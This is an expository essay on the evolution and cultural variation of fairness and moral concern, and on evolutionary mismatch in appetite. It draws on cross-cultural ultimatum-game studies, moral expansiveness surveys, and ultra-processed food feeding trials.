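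The Ache and the Hadza both share meat, but successful Ache hunters often leave their catch outside the camp for others to find, whereas Hadza hunters sometimes wait until dark to sneak meat home. In the ultimatum game, Hadza proposers offered less than the Ache, and responders rejected several of their low offers. The Au even rejected some offers of more than half. In their part of New Guinea, a large gift puts the recipient in debt to the giver, who may ask for repayment at an inconvenient time.

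Average offers were higher in societies where making a living required cooperation beyond the close family, and in those where people were more involved in markets and lived in larger, more complex communities. Together, these two features accounted for 47% of the variation in average offers. The measures were rough, since the field researchers ranked the societies by standing in a line and swapping places until everyone agreed on the order. Within societies, people who did more wage work or grew more cash crops did not consistently offer more, and Tsimane villages closer to a market town behaved no differently from remote ones.

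The researchers also adapted the game to local conditions. One explained it to the Ache by comparing it to how they share the fat of hunted animals, which may have raised their offers. But such adaptations can't explain all the differences, because Henrich used the same procedure with the Machiguenga, the Mapuche of Chile and students in Los Angeles, and their average offers were 26%, 34% and 48%.

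### Markets, religion and punishment

Henrich (2010) and a partly new team ran a second round with better measures, reported in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*. It covered 2,148 people in 15 populations, ten of them new, ranging from Hadza camps to workplaces in Accra, Ghana. The team measured market integration as the share of a household's calories that were bought rather than grown, hunted or fished, which ranged from zero among the Hadza to 100% in Accra.

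Participants played the ultimatum game, the dictator game and a version of the dictator game with a third player who could punish the dictator. If the dictator had $100 to divide, the third player received $50 and could spend $10 of it to take $30 away from the dictator. The third player gained nothing from this, so this version measured how much people would pay to punish unfairness towards someone else.

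Communities' average offers ranged from 26% to 47% in the dictator game, from 25% to 51% in the ultimatum game and from 20% to 43% in the game with a punisher. In all three, people offered more in communities that bought more of their food. When the share of food bought was 20 percentage points higher, the share offered was roughly two to three and a half points higher. The Au and a second New Guinea group, the Sursurunga, were exceptions because they made high offers but bought little of their food.

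Christians and Muslims offered six to ten points more than other participants in the ultimatum and dictator games. This evidence is weak because about nine in ten participants belonged to one of these religions, and the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for continent. Henrich calls any conclusion about religion tentative.

People in larger communities were more willing to punish low offers. Henrich argues that gossip and reputation keep people behaving fairly in a small village but work less well as a community grows, so its members have to punish unfairness directly. The first round fits this pattern less well. The Hadza live in camps of a few dozen people but rejected almost a quarter of offers, more than most other groups did.

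These comparisons can't show whether markets make people fairer. Communities that already treated strangers fairly may have found it easier to trade, or some other difference could explain both. In *Market Participation and Moral Decision-Making* (2023), Gustav Agneman and Esther Chevrot-Bianco ruled out differences between villages by comparing people within the same villages in Greenland. People who made their living through the market broke rules at the expense of anonymous others less often than people who didn't. The latter group also behaved better towards people from their own village than towards outsiders. However, honest people may be more likely to take up market work in the first place.

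### Getting less and getting more

In the formula, being behind and being ahead are separate sources of discomfort, and children seem to develop the two discomforts separately. Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015), in *The Ontogeny of Fairness in Seven Societies*, tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. An experimenter divided sweets or other snacks between two children, and one of them decided whether to accept the division. If that child refused, neither got anything.

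By middle childhood, children in all seven societies were refusing divisions that gave them less than the other child. Children in only three of the societies, Canada, the United States and Uganda, also came to refuse divisions that gave them more. Uganda is much poorer than the other two countries, so wealth alone does not explain the difference.

A child who refuses a smaller share than another child's may care about fairness, or may hate to see a rival do better, which would have more to do with status. In *Children Reject Inequity out of Spite* (2014), Katherine McAuliffe, Peter Blake and Felix Warneken found that children were more likely to refuse a smaller share if this also deprived the other child of the larger one. Refusing a larger share is better evidence of a concern for fairness, and it was also the response that varied between societies.

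### High stakes and lost wallets

People may reject unfair offers because the satisfaction of punishing a greedy stranger is worth more to them than a small sum such as $2. In experiments in the 1990s, raising the stakes to as much as three months' income hardly changed the results. But those experiments did not test this explanation well, because proposers rarely made low offers and responders had few chances to reject one.

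Steffen Andersen and colleagues got around this in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011) by wording their instructions to encourage low offers. They ran the game in villages in north-east India with stakes from 20 to 20,000 rupees. The highest stake was worth about 1,600 hours of local work, so someone who turned down a tenth of it would have given up about a month's pay. Rejections became rarer as the stakes rose, and at the highest stakes only one of 24 responders rejected an offer.

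This is a problem for Fehr and Schmidt's formula. If every amount in the game is a thousand times larger, the money and the gap between the players grow by the same factor, so people should reject the same shares as before. The Indian villagers probably still disliked low offers, but not enough to give up a month's pay to reject one.

*Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (2019), by Alain Cohn and colleagues, tested honesty in a small, everyday dealing with strangers. Research assistants handed in more than 17,000 wallets at the front desks of banks, hotels, museums and other institutions in 40 countries, saying they had found them in the street. Each wallet was transparent and contained business cards with an e-mail address, and some also held the equivalent of about $13. The researchers then waited to see whether the employee would contact the owner.

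Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. Adding money raised the rate in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, Britain and Poland, some wallets contained about $94, and employees reported 72% of those. Employees were also more likely to report a wallet if it contained a key, which was useful only to the owner, so they evidently cared somewhat about the owner. In surveys, people said that keeping a wallet with more money in it would feel more like stealing, so many employees may have been protecting their view of themselves as honest.

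Reporting rates ranged from 14% in China to 76% in Switzerland, but part of this gap may come from how the researchers measured honesty. In *Unraveling Controversies over Civic Honesty Measurement* (2023), Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment in China and also checked what had happened to the wallets. Few employees e-mailed the owner, as before, but most had kept the wallet safe for the owner to collect. In *What Do Cross-Country Surveys Tell Us about Social Capital?*, David Tannenbaum and the original team found that reporting rates were higher in countries where more people said strangers could be trusted. E-mailing the owner may therefore be a reasonable measure of impersonal trust, which seems to be greater where extended kinship is weaker, but it misses other ways of being honest.

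Front-desk staff also have a job to do and colleagues who may have seen the wallet arrive. Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer removed such pressures in *Natural-Field Dictator Game Shows No Altruistic Giving* (2013). A man at a Las Vegas bus stop gave casino chips to waiting strangers, saying he had no time to cash them before his flight. Another person stood nearby, and the recipient could easily have shared the chips. Nobody did unless told that it was an experiment. Generosity in the laboratory may depend heavily on feeling watched.

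### Treating strangers fairly without a second meeting

Fairness between people who meet often is easy to explain, because a partner can return good treatment or leave after bad treatment. In a single anonymous game, a player who gives money away gets nothing back, and a responder who rejects an offer gives up their share to punish someone they will never deal with again.

In *Game Theory and Human Evolution* (2006), Edward Hagen and Peter Hammerstein suggest that the human mind may be poorly adapted to these experiments. In small foraging groups, almost any act could affect a person's reputation, and people could rarely be certain that they would not meet again. Selection would therefore probably not have produced a separate response to complete anonymity. On this view, players who share with a stranger are applying instincts for dealing with neighbours.

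The Las Vegas result gives this idea some support, since people shared only when there were signs that they were being observed. Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues reported something similar in *Preferences, Property Rights, and Anonymity in Bargaining Games* (1994). In a dictator game where even the experimenter could not know who gave what, about two thirds of the dictators gave nothing.

Ernst Fehr and Joseph Henrich replied to this kind of explanation in *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?* (2003). They pointed out that people readily distinguish single from repeated encounters and cooperate more in repeated ones. They also doubted that ancestral people never met strangers. Henrich later added that misapplied instincts should operate in everyone, so they do not explain why offers vary so much between populations. An evolved rule that responds to local experience could produce some variation,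 but its defenders would still have to explain why people are fairer to anonymous partners in places with more market exchange.

Andrew Delton, Max Krasnow, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argue that generosity towards apparent strangers evolved because it was beneficial on average. Their simulations in *Evolution of Direct Reciprocity under Uncertainty Can Explain Human Generosity in One-Shot Encounters* (2011) start from the fact that nobody can be certain an encounter is the last. Treating a future partner as a passing stranger can ruin a valuable relationship, whereas being kind to someone who never returns loses only one favour.

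Suppose two people can do each other a favour each time they meet, and each favour takes 1 from the giver and is worth 3 to the recipient. One of them helps at the first meeting and then copies whatever the other did last. If they meet only once, the other person ends up with 2 by helping and 3 by refusing. If they meet ten times, helping every time brings 20 in total, while always refusing brings 3 at the first meeting and nothing afterwards. Helping therefore loses 1 in a single meeting but gains 17 over ten, so it is the better choice on average whenever the chance of meeting ten times rather than once is above one in eighteen. Someone who is 90% sure of never seeing the other again still does better on average by helping.

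This conclusion depends on the assumptions. Jörg Zimmermann and Charles Efferson argue in *One-Shot Reciprocity under Error Management Is Unbiased and Fragile* (2017) that such generosity evolves less reliably than the simulations suggest. Even if the explanation is right about foragers, the chance of meeting a particular stranger again in a city may be far below one in eighteen, and a rule that suited a camp would then be too generous. The explanation is therefore easier to combine with Hagen and Hammerstein's than the dispute suggests. It does not easily account for the cross-cultural results, however, because villagers often offer less than city dwellers even though they are much more likely to meet a partner again.

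Henrich attributes most fairness towards strangers to norms that people learn from their community and come to value for their own sake. Societies whose norms made it safe to trade with strangers grew richer and larger, and others copied them or came under their rule. This explanation accounts for the link with markets better than the others do. But it is harder to show that people valued a norm for its own sake than that they recognised a familiar situation. When the Orma played a game about contributing to a common fund, they named it after the *harambee*, a local collection that pays for projects such as schools and to which rich households are supposed to give more. Richer Orma gave more in that game but didn't offer more in the ultimatum game.

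### The drive and the norm

Henrich's explanation still depends on people having evolved to care about norms. They have to notice what others consider a fair share, want to comply, and feel angry when someone else doesn't. People probably inherit these tendencies, along with a dislike of getting less than the other person in a deal. Children in very different countries refuse to accept less than others, and people in none of the small-scale societies played as if they cared only about money.

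People appear to learn mostly from experience how large a fair share is, whether a stranger is entitled to one, and whether to object to getting more than others. A Machiguenga man who accepts 15% of the stake in an ultimatum game may still have a sense of fairness. Henrich reported in *Does Culture Matter in Economic Behavior?* (2000) that many Machiguenga responders thought they had just been unlucky not to be the proposer. They had no rule that entitled them to half, so they had no reason to resent a low offer.

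The drive for fairness is strong enough in industrial societies to affect wages and small dealings, though people set it aside when fairness becomes very expensive. It still serves its purpose well among colleagues and neighbours, who can reward good treatment and avoid a cheat. Strangers rely heavily on courts, refund policies and customer reviews. The drive's effect on fitness is unknown, because nobody has the records needed to compare how many descendants fair and unfair people leave.

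Modern norms have also extended the drive for fairness to dealings with people who can do nothing in return. An American eating at a diner far from home usually tips, and would feel stingy if he didn't, even though he will never see the waitress again. A customer in Japan, where tipping isn't the custom, doesn't tip and feels no guilt.

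## Concern for strangers and animals

People tip waitresses they don't know, who can at least thank them. They also send money to famine victims who will never know their names, and some give up eggs because of how farmers keep hens. Much of this help seems to come from empathic concern, a feeling for someone in need that makes a person want the need to end. It probably began with parental care, because a mother who felt her baby's distress would respond sooner, and later extended to companions who might return the help. On this account, empathic concern evolved to help children, relatives and members of one's own group, so it is puzzling that anyone feels it for a starving foreigner or a caged hen.

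### Pets

Borgi and colleagues found that dogs and cats, like babies, are more appealing when they have infantile features. In *Why Do People Love Their Pets?* (1997), the psychologist John Archer compared pets to cuckoo chicks, which get food by triggering the feeding response of another bird species.

People keep pets even in societies without modern wealth. In *Kinship with Monkeys* (2003), the anthropologist Loretta Cormier described the Guajá, a foraging people in the Brazilian Amazon who hunt monkeys for meat. When hunters kill a mother, they often bring her infant home, where women carry it and even breastfeed it.

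Wealth lets people spend far more on their pets. The American Pet Products Association put Americans' spending on pets at about $150 billion in 2024, roughly four times what *Giving USA* estimated they donated to international causes. In *Childhood Attachment to Pets* (2017), Hawkins and Williams surveyed more than a thousand Scottish children aged 7 to 12 and found that most felt strongly attached to their pets. Those with stronger attachments also had kinder attitudes to animals in general. Attachment to a pet may lead children to care about other animals, though kind children may also bond more easily with a pet.

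### Imagining a stranger's life

Adult strangers don't look like infants, but people can imagine what their lives are like. In *Empathy and Attitudes* (1997), Daniel Batson and colleagues played students an interview with a young woman who had AIDS. They told some students to imagine how she felt and others to stay objective. Those who imagined her feelings felt more empathy for her and reported better attitudes towards people with AIDS in general. A similar experiment with a convicted murderer improved attitudes towards murderers, but the effect was clear only when the researchers telephoned the students a week or two later.

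David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested a similar exercise on doorsteps in Miami for *Durably Reducing Transphobia* (2016). Canvassers spent about ten minutes encouraging voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, and to relate it to the experience of transgender people. Voters' attitudes toward transgender people improved, and the improvement lasted at least three months. In both studies, though, participants did not choose whose life to imagine.

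### Moral argument

The philosopher Peter Singer argued in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) that reasoning had widened people's concern for others. Suppose a man wants a larger share of the meat. To persuade his companions, he needs a reason that any of them could accept, which means treating his own interests as no more important than theirs. The same reasoning applies between groups, since his group is only one among many. Singer thought that people who followed this reasoning consistently would eventually count the interests of every creature that can suffer.

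Singer later worked with Eric Schwitzgebel and Bradford Cokelet to test whether such arguments change behaviour. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), they assigned 1,332 students to discuss the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Receipts from campus restaurants showed that the share of larger purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who discussed meat and stayed at 52% among those who discussed charity. The students could also watch a video on their topic, so an emotional response may explain part of the drop.

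In *Précis*, a summary of his book *Our Moral Fate*, Buchanan (2020) accepts that reasoning about consistency helped to widen concern. But he objects that people have always been able to reason this way, yet ideas of equality had little effect on laws and institutions until roughly the last three hundred years. Consistent reasoning can also justify exclusion if it starts from a false belief about who can think or suffer.

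### Security and institutions

Buchanan and Powell explain the timing in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* by comparing hostility towards outsiders to the armour of water fleas. Some water fleas grow spines and helmets only if they detect chemical traces of predators while developing, because armour slows them down and uses energy. Buchanan and Powell suggest that people likewise develop a narrow morality when they detect signs that outsiders might attack them, exploit them, compete for their resources or infect them. Where there are no such signs, hostility only deprives them of trade, marriage partners and allies.

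On this view, inclusive morality becomes common and stable only where people have overcome the harsh conditions of the ancestral past, and it can erode if those conditions return or if leaders convince people that they have. Buchanan adds that humans came to reproduce so successfully that they could hold moral commitments that did nothing for their fitness. Mass literacy, rising living standards and a culture of giving reasons then helped some societies adopt such commitments.

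Sauer (2019), in *Butchering Benevolence Moral Progress beyond the Expanding Circle*, replies that this view concedes too much to pessimists about human nature. If concern widens only among people who are already safe and prosperous, it will be out of reach in the poor and violent places that need it most. He would rather rely on institutions that work regardless of what people feel. For example, a nurse in a public hospital treats a foreigner because it is her job, and her wages are paid by taxpayers who have never thought about him.

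### Measuring the circle

*Moral expansiveness* (Crimston, Bain and colleagues, 2016) introduced the Moral Expansiveness Scale, psychology's first graded measure of how widely people extend moral concern. People place each of 30 entities, from a close friend to a coral reef, in one of four zones. The inner circle (3 points) is for those whose welfare they feel personally obliged to protect. The other zones are the outer circle (2), the fringes of concern (1) and outside the moral boundary (0). Total scores can range from 0 to 90.

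Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues (2018), in *Moral expansiveness short form*, report the following averages from an online survey of Americans.

| Group | Average standing (0–3) |
|---|---|
| Family and friends | 2.90 |
| In-group, such as a co-worker | 2.06 |
| Revered people, such as an aid worker | 1.90 |
| Marginalised people, such as a refugee | 1.79 |
| Out-group, such as a foreign citizen | 1.54 |
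| Environment, such as a coral reef | 1.36 |
| More sentient animals, such as a chimpanzee | 1.30 |
| Less sentient animals, such as a chicken | 1.16 |
| Plants, such as a rose bush | 1.05 |
| Villains, such as a murderer | 0.46 |

People can place a chicken in a circle of moral concern without giving anything up for it. Crimston and colleagues found that people with higher totals were more willing to die to save others from a dictator, but the correlation was only 0.24 and the scenario was hypothetical. The total also doesn't show whom people care about. Someone who puts 15 entities in the inner circle and the other 15 outside the boundary scores 45, as does someone who splits all 30 evenly between the outer circle and the fringes.

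Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues (2023), in *Moral expansiveness around the world*, gave the moral expansiveness scale to 6,665 people at universities in 36 countries. The average score was 45.93, and only about 4% of the variation was between countries. Within countries, people who trusted others more extended moral concern more widely. A country's wealth, general prosperity, level of democracy and homicide rate did not predict its average score. This fits poorly with Buchanan and Powell's account, which implies that people in safe, rich countries should be more inclusive. But the test is weak because university students are probably among the more secure people in any country.

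*Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2025) reports a survey of nationally representative samples totalling 63,788 people in 60 countries. Interviewers asked people to imagine dividing $1,000, or a comparable local sum, between two other people who were equally well off. In some questions, one recipient was a relative, friend, neighbour or person of the same religion or ethnicity, and the other was a random stranger from the same country. In another question, the recipients were a compatriot and someone from anywhere in the world.

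On average, people gave 63.4% to the person closer to them. Cappelen and colleagues interpret such choices using a simple model in which each extra dollar matters less to a recipient who already has more. With one version of the model, the share that goes to the closer person is

a / (a + b)

where a is how much weight the giver puts on the closer person's welfare and b is the weight on the stranger's. Someone who gives 63.4% therefore cares about 1.7 times as much about the closer person. The formula measures only relative concern, so a miser and a saint who both divide the money equally get the same score.

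About a quarter of people always divided the money equally. In 55 of the 60 countries, people favoured family more than any other group. When the interviewers asked what would be morally right, the average share for the closer person fell by only 0.6 percentage points, so many people evidently think they ought to favour those closer to them.

The average share given to the more distant person ranged from about 26% in China, India and Israel to 46% in Ethiopia. It was slightly lower in richer countries, which is stronger evidence against the idea that inclusive morality is a luxury. City dwellers and graduates were more universalist in rich Western countries but less so in poorer ones. Countries with a history of tight kinship networks were less universalist.

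Cappelen and colleagues also found more universalism among people who had lived longer under democracy, even when comparing people of different ages within the same country. However, that result depends on a correction to the data. People gave more to the stranger in about 11% of decisions, and the researchers concluded that many of these answers were mistakes and reversed about half of them. Without this correction, most of their findings hold, but the effect of living under democracy is no longer statistically significant.

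### What children think about animals

Young children seem to value animals much more than adults do. In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (2021), Matti Wilks and colleagues asked American children aged 5 to 9 whom to save from disasters. Many valued a dog's life as highly as a person's. They valued pigs less, but most would save ten pigs over one person, whereas nearly all adults would save one person over a hundred pigs. According to *Reasoning to Justify Eating Animals Varies With Age* (2025), researchers have replicated the result in Poland. In Britain, children aged 9 to 11 were less likely than adults to class farmed animals as food and thought people should treat pigs better.

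This pattern conflicts with the idea that moral concern starts narrow and widens. Children may start with fairly broad concern and learn from adults to give people much higher priority than animals. However, children's answers have no consequences for them, and they may not yet understand what a human death means to others.

Adults' reasoning often narrows their concern for animals. *Reasoning to Justify Eating Animals Varies With Age* cites research showing that adults play down the intelligence of animals they eat and say it is natural to rank some species above others. But beliefs about intelligence can't fully explain this ranking. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* reports that people gave humans more moral protection even when the animals had greater mental capacities. *Speciesism in everyday language* describes a similar gap between pets, which some people consider almost persons,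 and animals reared for food.

### Abolition, animal protection and mass killing

Nobody measured moral concern in 1750, so the historical evidence is what people did and what laws they passed. In 1792 about 400,000 Britons signed petitions against the slave trade, although few of them could have known an enslaved person. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and slavery in most of the empire in 1833.

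In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that suppressing the Atlantic slave trade cost Britain nearly 2% of its national income a year for sixty years, which is hard to see as self-interest. The historian Eric Williams had argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that abolition suited Britain because its sugar colonies were declining, but Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that their trade was still growing when Parliament acted. Kaufmann and Pape think the religious campaigners were moved mainly by a wish to rid their own country of sin, rather than by universal sympathy.

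In 1822 Britain's Parliament made it an offence to ill-treat horses, cattle and sheep, and the European Union banned the barest cages for laying hens from 2012. Some philosophers argue that concern expands as people cooperate with more of the world, but Buchanan points out that this can't explain concern for animals that people will never cooperate with.

Over the same period, people have come to raise and kill far more animals. People now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for meat, roughly ten times as many as in 1961, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Most are chickens, and most chickens live in crowded industrial sheds. Many people will evidently vote for a protection that they don't pay for in the shop. In 2008 about 63% of Californian voters supported a ban on the most cramped cages for hens, although most of the eggs Californians bought came from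 caged hens.

Concern for people did not grow steadily either. The Nazi government passed one of the strictest animal protection laws in Europe in 1933 and later murdered about six million Jews. In Rwanda in 1994, Hutu killed at least half a million Tutsi in about a hundred days, and many of the killers were neighbours of their victims. The 210 convicted perpetrators Scott Straus interviewed for *The Order of Genocide* (2006) spoke more of wartime fear and pressure from other Hutu than of long-standing hatred. Their accounts fit Buchanan and Powell's idea that people turn on outsiders when they feel threatened, though prisoners have reason to play down their hatred.

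The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *The Narrowing Circle* that people who say the moral circle has expanded overlook those it no longer includes. Many societies had duties to gods, sacred animals and dead ancestors, and the unborn have lost legal protection in many countries. Some of these changes reflect different beliefs about the facts. A woman hasn't become callous if she stops leaving food for her grandfather's spirit because she no longer thinks he can be hungry. The unborn are a harder case, because people who agree about the biology can still disagree about what they owe a fetus. Even so, the circle has not simply expanded, since ancient Greeks and Romans honoured their ancestors but left unwanted newborns to die.

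### One victim and many

People often don't give more when more lives are at stake, so empathy is not a reliable guide to need. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000.

Concern can even fall as the number of victims rises, which psychologists call compassion fade. Sauer cites research suggesting that concern starts to weaken with the second victim. People also help less when they think about all those they cannot reach. In *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic gave participants $5 and a chance to donate some of it to fight hunger in Africa. People donated an average of $2.38 after reading about a girl called Rokia and $1.14 after reading statistics about millions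 of people. Those who read both gave $1.43.

This contrast between one named victim and a statistic is less reliable than its fame suggests. Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined earlier studies in *The Identifiable Victim Effect* (2016) and found an average correlation of only 0.05. In *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (2023), Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the Rokia experiment with about a thousand people and found no clear effect.

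People may also hold back their feelings to avoid the expense of acting on them. In *Escaping Affect* (2011), Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne showed participants either one child or eight children from Darfur. Those who expected a request for money felt less for the eight than for the one, but those who expected no request did not. If this is right, compassion fade is partly a way to save money, and people could feel more for large numbers if helping them cost less. Taxes lower the cost to each person to some extent by spreading it, and people don't have to feel anything when they pay.

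### Explaining concern for outsiders

Empathy may be a broader drive than its origins suggest. In one scenario Buchanan and Powell describe, early humans lived in tiny, isolated families, so almost anyone they met was a relative and a disposition to help everyone would have worked well enough. Culture would have narrowed that disposition later, as groups grew and began to compete. Buchanan and Powell admit that the evidence from other apes counts against this scenario, because chimpanzees and bonobos live in groups. The children who would save ten pigs over one person are better evidence of a broad starting point. On this reading, someone who helps a foreigner is using the drive much as it evolved to work, though the first people to have it could not have met such a person.

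Care for pets is easier to explain as a misfire. Pets receive care that would otherwise go to children or companions, largely because they resemble infants and live in the house. People care less about pigs, which can also suffer, and may eat them. A drive that had generalised to suffering itself would depend less on looks and familiarity.

Neither explanation accounts for much of abolition or the law on hens' cages. Chickens have few infantile features, hardly anyone bonds with one, and they suffer in such large numbers that compassion tends to fail. Argument, religion and law probably explain much of both changes. Empathy may have motivated some of the first campaigners, but farmers obey a cage ban because of the fines. People in countries with different histories of kinship also divide money differently, which fits the idea that culture does much to determine whom people care about.

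To separate these explanations, researchers could test young children in herding or farming communities, where adults kill animals in front of them. If those children also start by valuing animals highly, it will be harder to attribute the American and Polish results to pets and picture books. Experiments could also vary an animal's appearance while holding its suffering constant. If people's willingness to help depends on how the animal looks rather than how much it suffers, that would favour the misfire explanation.

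To test the role of culture and institutions, researchers need to know whether feelings changed before or after the law did. The Moral Expansiveness Scale is only ten years old, and Cappelen and colleagues collected their answers between September 2020 and February 2021, so neither can show whether concern grew over the past two centuries. Asking the same questions before and after a country bans cages or admits many refugees would at least show the order of events in future cases.

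## Appetites that persist but no longer serve their function

People usually enjoy keeping a pet and come to little harm, even if the animal gets care that evolved for children. Some other drives do more damage when they respond to modern substitutes. A liking for sweetness, for example, can now lead people to eat enough sweet food to make them ill.

This kind of mismatch starts with a cue that usually came with a benefit, as sweetness came with energy. People later found ways to supply the cue without the benefit, or to supply much more of both than anyone can use, but they still respond to the cue as they did before.

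If nine in ten sweet things in a forest were ripe fruit with 50 calories each, and the rest had none, eating something sweet would give a person who was often short of food 45 calories on average. A can of diet cola has almost no calories, and a can of regular cola has about 140, but most people who drink it have already eaten enough.

### Exaggerated stimuli in birds

Herring gulls have a red spot on their yellow bills, and hungry chicks peck at it until the parent regurgitates food. In a related species, *Lasting benefits of embryonic eavesdropping on parent-parent communication* reports a high correlation between how often chicks peck and how much their parents feed them. Around 1950 the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen found that herring gull chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. Gull colonies contain no such rods, so selection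 had never favoured chicks that ignored them.

Biologists call an object like the rod a supernormal stimulus, because it gets a stronger response than the natural stimulus it exaggerates. Adult birds also preferred to sit on a giant dummy egg, even one of the wrong colour and shape, according to *Fluorescent proteins function as a prey attractant*. The paper's own experiments suggest that a jellyfish exploits the same weakness in young rockfish, which swim towards its fluorescent lures.

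Exaggerating a natural signal doesn't always strengthen the response, however. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* describes an experiment in which researchers played the begging calls of cuckoo chicks to nesting barn swallows. They expected the swallows to bring more food, but the males brought less. A product that exaggerates something natural may therefore have no special power over people, and only a test can settle whether it does.

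### Feeding trials

Babies like sweet liquids from birth, so people don't have to learn this preference. Hadza foragers get roughly 15% of their calories from honey, according to *Honey, Hadza, Hunter-Gatherers, and Human Evolution* (2014), by Frank Marlowe and colleagues. They remain lean, but they have to climb trees and risk bee stings to get the honey.

Doughnuts and chocolate contain plenty of both fat and carbohydrate, but few natural foods apart from milk do. In *Supra-Additive Effects of Combining Fat and Carbohydrate on Food Reward* (2018), Alexandra DiFeliceantonio and colleagues asked people to bid for snacks. Participants bid more for snacks that combined fat and carbohydrate than for snacks that were mainly one or the other, even though they liked them equally and the calories were the same.

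Ultra-processed foods, such as sweets and mass-produced bread, are industrial products made largely from refined ingredients and additives. To test whether they cause overeating, Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019), in *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, had twenty adults live on a hospital ward for four weeks, eating ultra-processed food for two weeks and unprocessed food for the other two, in random order. Staff served participants about twice as much food as they needed and told them to eat as much or as little as they wanted. The meals served on the two diets had the same calories and closely matched amounts of sugar, fat, salt and fibre.

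Participants ate about 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet. They gained 0.9 kg on it and lost 0.9 kg on the other, though some of the change was probably water. They ate about the same amount of sugar on both diets and rated the meals as equally pleasant, so a taste for sweetness alone doesn't explain these results.

Participants ate the ultra-processed meals faster. The solid food in those meals also had about 85% more calories per gram, because the researchers had matched the overall averages by dissolving fibre in the drinks. The ultra-processed diet also contained slightly less protein, which could explain at most about half of the extra calories if people keep eating until they have had enough protein.

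Later trials changed these features while keeping the food ultra-processed. Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025), in *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, gave 41 people in the Netherlands two diets that differed in texture. Participants consumed 369 fewer calories a day on the diet with textures that were eaten more slowly, and how much they liked the meals did not explain the difference. In an 11-day trial, *The sustained effect of texture-based eating rate on food intake*, people did not compensate later for having eaten less.

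Hall's second trial produced similar preliminary results. Fortune (2025) reports that its first 18 participants ate about 1,000 more calories a day on an ultra-processed diet that was energy-dense and "hyperpalatable" than on minimally processed food. They ate less when the researchers changed those two qualities, although the diet was still more than 80% ultra-processed. *From scarcity to ultra-processed foods* explains that researchers can measure palatability by asking people how pleasant a food is or by measuring how much fat, sugar or other ingredients it contains, so a food can count as hyperpalatable even if people don't rate it as unusually pleasant.

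The trials suggest that people overeat as much because of how they stop eating as because of what they like. Fullness takes time to build up, so someone chewing tough meat or fibrous tubers feels full after a modest number of calories, but someone eating a soft burger can swallow many more before feeling full. However, *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?* reanalysed the meals from Hall's first trial and found that people did respond to the calories in energy-rich meals.

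In *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*, Dicken, Jassil and colleagues (2025) studied people outside a hospital ward. They delivered food to 55 overweight adults in England, who spent eight weeks on each of two diets, one minimally processed and one ultra-processed. Both met official dietary guidelines. On the minimally processed diet, participants lost about 2% of their weight, compared with 1% on the ultra-processed diet, and reported a bigger improvement in controlling cravings. Ultra-processed food therefore doesn't always make people gain weight, but these participants ate unusually healthy versions of it. Fewer than one in a thousand British adults follow all the guidelines.

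### Diet or inactivity

People in rich countries also sit more, which could explain why they are fatter even if their diet did no harm. McGrosky, Luke and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Energy expenditure and obesity across the economic spectrum*, using measurements from 4,213 adults in 34 populations, from Hadza foragers to Norwegians. Participants drank water containing rare forms of hydrogen and oxygen. The body loses the hydrogen only in water but the oxygen in both water and carbon dioxide, so the difference between the two rates of loss shows how much carbon dioxide people produce and therefore how much energy they burn.

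People in richer countries burned more energy in total because they had bigger bodies. After adjusting for body size, McGrosky and colleagues estimated that total expenditure was about 6% lower in the most developed population than in the least. The difference was mainly in energy used at rest, since energy spent on activity did not fall significantly.

Lower energy expenditure could account for only about a tenth of the extra body fat in richer populations. McGrosky and colleagues attribute most of the rest to people eating more or absorbing more of what they eat. They inferred this largely by elimination because they lacked detailed records of what most participants ate. In the 25 populations with suitable data, people had more body fat where ultra-processed food made up more of the diet, but this correlation does not establish that the food caused the difference.

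Obesity harms health, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the number of descendants people have. *Natural Selection in a Contemporary Human Population* (Byars et al., 2010) found that stouter women in Framingham, Massachusetts, tended to have slightly more children. The appetite for rich food can therefore harm people without natural selection removing it.

### Sweetness without sugar

Non-caloric sweeteners separate the cue from the benefit almost completely. Saccharin, which chemists discovered in 1879, activates the same taste receptor as sugar but provides no energy. Cofnas (2016), in *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch*, defines mismatch as a change in the environment that stops a trait from producing the effect selection favoured it for, or makes it worse at doing so. By that definition, every diet cola is a mismatch, because the liking for sweetness no longer brings energy.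 But someone who has plenty to eat may be better off without the energy, so the result need not be bad for the drinker. (Proponents of the drift claim often use sweeteners as an example.)

When sugar is removed from children's drinks, their bodies don't seem to compensate fully. In *A Trial of Sugar-free or Sugar-Sweetened Beverages and Body Weight in Children* (2012), Janne de Ruyter and colleagues gave 641 Dutch children a small drink every day containing either sugar or sweeteners, without telling them which. After 18 months, children in the sugar-free group had gained about a kilogram less.

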